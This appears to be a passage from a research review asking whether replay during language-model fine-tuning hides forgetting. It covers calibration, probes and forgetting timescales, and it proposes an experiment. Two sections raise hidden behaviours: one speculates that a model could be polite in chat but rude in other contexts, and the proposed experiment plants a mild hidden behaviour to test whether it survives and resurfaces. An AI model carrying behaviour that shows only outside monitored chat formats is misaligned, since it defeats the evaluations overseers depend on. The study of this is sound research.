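The closest evidence of masking in language models comes from supervised training. *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) fine-tuned five models on sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks and tracked their accuracy and conformal coverage, a measure of confidence.

To use this measure, researchers choose a probability threshold that the right option exceeds on 90% of held-out questions. The model then returns every option above the threshold, and coverage is the share of new questions for which this set contains the right option. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a model gives four options probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%. The second option is right, and the set includes it. If training changes the probabilities to 93%, 5%, 1% and 1%, the set contains only the first option. The model's top answer is wrong both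 before and after training, so accuracy hasn't changed, but coverage has fallen.

The table shows how many points Llama 3 8B lost on earlier tasks after a long mixed sequence of legal questions, exam questions and news classification.

| Training | Accuracy loss | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| Replay of 1% of the old data | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| Replay of 5% of the old data | 1.7 | 22.8 |

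With 5% replay, $\rho$ is 80% for accuracy but 31% for coverage, so a developer who checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

Choosing a new threshold for each task, using 200 held-out questions, cut the coverage loss to 1.8 points without further training. Shihab and colleagues conclude that the old threshold had gone out of date and that the model had not irreparably lost any capability. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a new threshold can restore coverage for any model, even one that gives all four options the same probability, by including every option in the set. Their conclusion depends on how large the sets became, which they don't report.

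Their most dramatic example is also weaker than it looks. After a smaller model was trained on an unrelated task, its coverage on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy moved by two points. But MNLI has three possible answers and the model's accuracy started at 30%, so it was guessing before and after the training and had little accuracy to lose.

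A method designed to reduce forgetting without replay can still leave calibration damaged. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) evaluates models' stated confidence on TruthfulQA with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Supervised fine-tuning made this score worse, and the paper's method, which adjusts the learning rate, still left it 9.1 points worse than before training.

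### Calibration under replay in image classifiers

*Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results for replay in image and game-playing networks. The networks learned several tasks in turn, with or without a memory of 2,000 to 4,000 old examples. Each cell in the table gives the results for no replay, replay and joint training on all the tasks at once.

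| Task | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.9, 91.0, 93.0 | 70.3, 3.8, 4.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR100) | 7.9, 40.4, 64.4 | 72.4, 38.4, 14.6 |
| Satellite images | 19.8, 80.6, 91.5 | 76.6, 11.1, 4.5 |
| Moves in Atari games | 20.6, 29.3, 55.1 | 34.6, 48.9, 2.2 |

On CIFAR100, replay closed 58% of the accuracy gap between no replay and joint training, and 59% of the calibration gap. On the other two image tasks, it also restored calibration at least as well as accuracy. Only the Atari results look as if replay raised the score without restoring the ability, since accuracy rose while calibration got worse.

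The form of the replay loss may explain the Atari result. A variant called DER++ also stores the output scores that the network gave each old example and trains the network to keep producing them, much as KL replay does for language models. DER++ reduced the Atari ECE to 12.5%, with slightly higher accuracy than ordinary replay. But on the photographs and satellite images, the two methods had nearly the same ECE. *TriRE* (2023) also reports that calibration differs between methods on CIFAR100 when the memory holds 200 images.

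A good calibration score can also hide a loss of accuracy. On CIFAR100, the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) with ordinary replay was 14.6%, as good as joint training. Li, Piccoli and colleagues achieved this by fitting a temperature partly on stored examples after each task and keeping it in place during later training. Final accuracy was only 15.3%, compared with 40.4% for replay alone.

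### What probes find after replay

In the simplest kind of masking, a network memorises the replayed examples. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks while replaying 50 or 100 stored images from each old task. After training, the error was close to zero on the stored images but much higher on other images from the same tasks.

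They explain this by treating the network's weights as a position in a landscape whose height is the error on an old task. Replay kept the weights in the valley where they had settled after the old task, which is why it helped at all. Training on the new task then pulled them towards the edge of the valley. That edge is in a slightly different place when error is measured only on the stored images, so weights with low error on those images already have higher error on the rest of the old task's images.

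Storing more images made the replay more representative. Average accuracy on CIFAR10 after five tasks rose from 46.7% with 100 stored images in total to 70.7% with 1,000. Replaying fresh pretraining text carries less risk of overfitting to the replayed examples than replaying a small archive of chosen answers, because the model rarely sees the same passage twice.

Checking for damage to a network's internal features requires a probe, a classifier fit to those features. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls a drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and a drop in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting. If only the network's accuracy drops, the features still separate the classes learned earlier, but the output layer no longer uses them properly.

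In tests on image classifiers with different amounts of replay, small memories prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting persisted until the memory was much larger, and the gap between the two closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. Networks pretrained on a large image collection showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay.

This is the reverse of masking, because the network keeps the features but its score falls. This happens because a few stored examples cluster tightly in the network's feature space. Many boundaries separate these clusters perfectly, but most of them misclassify some of the images that the network no longer sees, which are more spread out.

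Lanzillotta and colleagues also prove that, after long training, any amount of replay keeps old classes at least partly separable. The separation scales with

$$r^2=\frac{\pi^2}{(1-\pi)^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the old structure that replay maintains. At $\pi=0.5$, $r^2$ is 1, but at $\pi=0.1$ it is about 0.01, so the guaranteed separation may be too faint to be useful.

In one of their variants, they compressed the features for CIFAR100 into ten dimensions and split its 100 classes into four tasks. Having more classes than dimensions makes this variant closer to a language model, which has many more possible tokens than dimensions in its internal state. The table shows the points lost with 5% replay.

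| How the tasks differ | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, shared output layer | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| New images under the same labels | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| New classes, separate output layers | 18.5 | 14.9 |

The features also got worse here, which fits poorly with the claim that a small memory is enough to protect them, but the answers got worse by more than the features in every row. If language models behave the same way, replay should seldom repair a task's score while leaving its features ruined. Any hidden damage would more likely be to abilities that neither the replay nor the tests covered, or to the confidence and variety of answers.

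A probe's result also needs to be compared with the result from a model that never had the ability. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines methods for making an image classifier forget a class. Four of them cut accuracy on that class to zero or nearly zero, but probes still recognised it 70% to 83% of the time. Some of that recognition could come from general features, such as edges and textures, that would separate the class even in a network that had never seen it.

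### How soon the damage becomes lasting

The timing of measurements also matters. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them, with supervised training and no replay, on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own writing, but their ability to interpret those rules in text they were given faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

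The two changes responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$. With the Adam optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly $\eta$. A gradient that keeps pointing the same way moves it by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, whereas random noise moves it by about $\eta\sqrt t$. To cover a distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t_{\text{steady}}\propto\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{noise}}\propto\Big(\frac{D}{\eta}\Big)^2$$

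Models stopped using the deleted rules according to the formula for a steady gradient, and lost their internal representations of the rules according to the formula for noise. Tripling the learning rate would therefore make a model stop using the rules three times as soon, but would damage its representations of them nine times as soon.

The researchers saw a similar order of events in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, it had almost stopped writing in French. If training on French resumed at that point, its French came back immediately, but once its representations had begun to decay, it relearned French much more slowly. In released Qwen coding models, which the researchers trained to use particular formatting, the change in output and the decay of representations happened at different times only in some cases.

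Regularizing the weights towards their original values left the early suppression unchanged but could preserve the representations. A remedy can protect a model's knowledge without changing its output. A test of replay needs to measure both at more than one point in training, since a probe at step 100 could miss damage that appears at step 10,000.

### What the replay loss leaves free

One reason to expect masking in preference fine-tuning is that the two losses apply to different text. KL replay compares the old and new models' predictions on old text, while the preference loss acts on answers to chat prompts. A model flexible enough to set its predictions for each kind of text independently could match the old model on every document and still give the preferred answer 98% of the time when only 60% of people prefer it. Raising the replay weight would not change those answers, because the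 replay loss would already be zero.

Replaying documents with next-token training rewards calibrated predictions in documents, but not in chat answers. A model might therefore show good calibration on a multiple-choice question laid out like a page of an exam book, but none on the same question in a chat. The model can easily learn to treat the two differently because chat formats begin with special markers that never appear in ordinary documents.

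Replay could even make hidden behaviours more likely. Web text contains insults, and replay keeps them probable in passages that resemble a hostile forum, while preference training makes them improbable in chat. The model could therefore learn to be polite in chat but rude in other contexts. No one has shown that this happens, but neither loss penalises it.

### Whether shared weights carry the protection across

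One objection is that real models use the same weights for documents and chat, so their predictions on the two can't change independently. Protecting either should therefore help protect the other.

An approximation shows how far this goes. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, note that for a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence from the original model is roughly a quadratic function of $\Delta$. On replay text, this gives

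$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

The matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) records how strongly the predictions on that text react to a change in each direction. Suppose preference training alone would move the weights by $\Delta_i$ in direction $i$ before settling, with a resistance of $h$ to further movement. Adding replay with weight $\lambda$ reduces the movement to

$$\Delta_i^{R}=\frac{h}{h+\lambda F_i}\,\Delta_i$$

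With $h=1$ and $\lambda=10$, the weights move only 9% as far as they otherwise would along a direction that strongly affects old text ($F_i=1$), while movement along a direction that affects only chat ($F_i=0$) is not reduced. Shared weights therefore extend protection only against changes that would also have disturbed the model's predictions on old text.

Experiments would have to determine how much of the narrowing and overconfidence falls into that category. The common shifts that Palit and colleagues found in language models would probably change predictions on old text, so replay should counteract them. A change that depends on the chat markers might not affect those predictions at all.

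In some experiments, replaying one kind of text does affect performance on other tasks. In InstructGPT's smallest model, for example, adding pretraining text undid all of RLHF's improvement in truthfulness, even though that text was not chosen to affect how the model answers questions.

Moussa and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their archive came from one set of databases, but replaying it also preserved variety on unfamiliar ones. They scored models by how often, and how much, two random correct queries differed in structure. On the unfamiliar databases, the model with replay scored 31.4%, above the base model's 27.9%, and none of the other trained models matched the base model. All of these questions still asked for database queries, so they tested only whether the protection extended to similar tasks. In maths, a less similar task, the model with replay stayed within a point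 of the base model when both had many attempts, but that score measures whether a model finds an answer, not how many different ways it finds.

### What replay studies have measured

A replay study can reveal masking only if it measures something the replay wasn't designed to improve. The table lists what guided the replay settings in the main experiments and how the researchers judged the outcome.

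| Study and training | Basis for the replay settings | Measures of success |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, RLHF | Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP | Public tests, labellers' preferences, truthfulness, toxicity |
| Lin and colleagues, rejection sampling | Several amounts of text, compared on the final tests | Reward, common sense, reading, translation |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues, DPO for speech | A fixed weight, with two sources of recordings | Stress on the chosen word, loudness, sound quality, listeners' ratings |
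| Marek and colleagues, supervised | A strong fixed weight, or several compared by loss on text | Loss on old text, three multiple-choice tests |
| Riemer and colleagues, supervised | Web text chosen to resemble pretraining data | General knowledge, learning of the new task |
| Moussa and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a checker | A fixed weight of 5% | Pass@k, variety of correct queries, strategies kept |
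| Shihab and colleagues, supervised | 1% or 5% of the old data | Accuracy, coverage, ECE |

The studies mostly measured accuracy on familiar benchmarks. Those that also measured other things usually found further effects. Measuring coverage revealed damage that accuracy had missed, and counting strategies revealed differences between methods with the same pass@128. In the speech experiment, only the measurements of loudness and sound quality showed that one kind of replay had changed the voice.

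Riemer and colleagues show why the choice of measure can matter even for knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen chat models on tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines, training a number of parameters equal to less than 0.5% of the model's total. Fine-tuning on these tasks alone badly damaged the models' general abilities. Adding both next-token prediction on public web text and a KL penalty on the new task's examples nearly eliminated the damage. Yet in Marek and colleagues' Llama experiment, next-token prediction on text the model hadn't written increased forgetting. The KL penalty may account for the difference, or the two sets of tests may have measured different kinds of damage. Running both methods on the same tests would settle which explanation is right.

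No published study appears to have measured calibration, diversity and hidden behaviours after preference fine-tuning with replay. InstructGPT, the largest test of replay in preference training, comes closest with its ratings of truthfulness and toxicity, but these do not measure the model's confidence or how much its answers varied. It is therefore unknown whether replay masks losses in this kind of training.

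### An experiment that could decide

The experiment should start from one instruction-tuned model with public pretraining data, such as Olmo 3. Before anything else, researchers would teach it facts about invented people and plant a mild hidden behaviour, so that they know what the model contains. They would then train copies of it on the same preference pairs, with several random seeds for each of three conditions:

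- DPO without replay
- DPO with KL replay on pretraining text
- DPO with KL replay on the starting model's own varied answers to other chat prompts

Only half of the invented facts would appear in the replayed text. If the model still recalls only that half, replay has protected those particular facts and not the ability to recall facts in general.

Replay may also weaken preference learning, and a model that has learned less will have changed less. A fair comparison therefore uses checkpoints trained with and without replay that rank unseen preference pairs equally well. Because the preference loss partly rewards narrowing itself, researchers should report results throughout training, not only at one matched point.

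They would choose the replay weight on one group of tasks and judge it on another that they had not looked at. The measurements would cover:

- questions that flip from right to wrong, with repeated runs of the starting model to show how many flip by chance
- ECE and AUROC for the same questions in document and chat formats
- variety of meaning among many answers to each prompt, and among the correct answers where a checker exists
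- probes for the invented facts, both the probe fitted to the starting model and a new one fitted after training
- how quickly brief retraining on some of the facts brings back the others
- how easily limited-parameter fine-tuning brings out the planted behaviour

Using both probes matters because training can move information without destroying it. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the model still contains the fact in another form. The test also needs enough questions to detect small differences. With 10,000 questions and a flip rate of 5%, the uncertainty from the choice of questions is about 0.2 points, so a one-point difference between conditions is detectable if the seeds agree.

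The four views of what preference fine-tuning does predict different results:

| View | DPO without replay | DPO with replay of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Scores and probes get worse, and relearning is slow | All three stay close to the starting model on what the text covers |
| Little is lost | Unseen tasks barely change during the preference step | Almost no difference |
| Hiding | Scores fall, but new probes work and relearning is fast | Scores stay up, while probes and relearning look much as they do without replay |
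| A direct result of the objective | Chat answers become less varied and more confident | Chat answers narrow about as much as without replay |

More than one row could be right, because the views partly concern different measurements. If replay only masks the loss, the model trained with replay would score well, but its chat calibration or variety would be no better than without replay. Comparing the two kinds of replay would test the argument about shared weights. If replaying pretraining text protects the variety of chat answers as much as replaying chat answers does, the protection carries over through shared weights. If only replaying chat answers helps, developers have to replay the kind of text whose variety they want to keep.

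Even a smaller version would be informative. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of Olmo 3's answers before and after DPO, so researchers could rerun only that stage with a replay term and repeat the same measurements.
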